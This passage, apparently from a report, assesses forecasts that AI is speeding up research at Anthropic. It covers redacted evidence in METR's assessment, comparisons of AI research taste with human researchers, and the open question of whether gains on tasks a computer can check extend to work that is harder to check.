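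The last date moved later when the group also required its model to match a factor of 1.2 in May. This happened because a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means that AI's effect on the pace of progress grew more slowly than in a typical run matched only to the November factor.

The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods draw on evidence from Anthropic and outsiders can't check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

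Several parts of this forecast don't require items to work alike for people and AI systems. The estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed compares the company with its own past. Reported uplift and the share of tasks automated concern real work, and Epoch AI's index compares only AI systems. These parts could still be wrong for other reasons, such as staff overestimating how much AI helps them.

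Unequal item difficulty is a bigger problem for research taste, because the group's model places AI systems on a scale of human researchers. In the median run that matches the factor of 1.7, AI already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026. This assumes that an AI system with a median researcher's score would choose about as well as that researcher across the whole range of research decisions. In METR's November update, staff found none of the evaluations that models designed clearly useful, which casts some doubt on that assumption. But that was a single task, and Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers may have stronger ones.

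The prediction that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks depends most on the comparison with people. It covers work far from coding and AI research, including work whose results nobody can check quickly. Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to such work. Researchers can't settle that from a faster trend on checkable tasks, however accurately they measure it. To estimate when AI will beat experts this broadly, forecasters would need repeated results from AI systems and experts doing the work that is harder to check.
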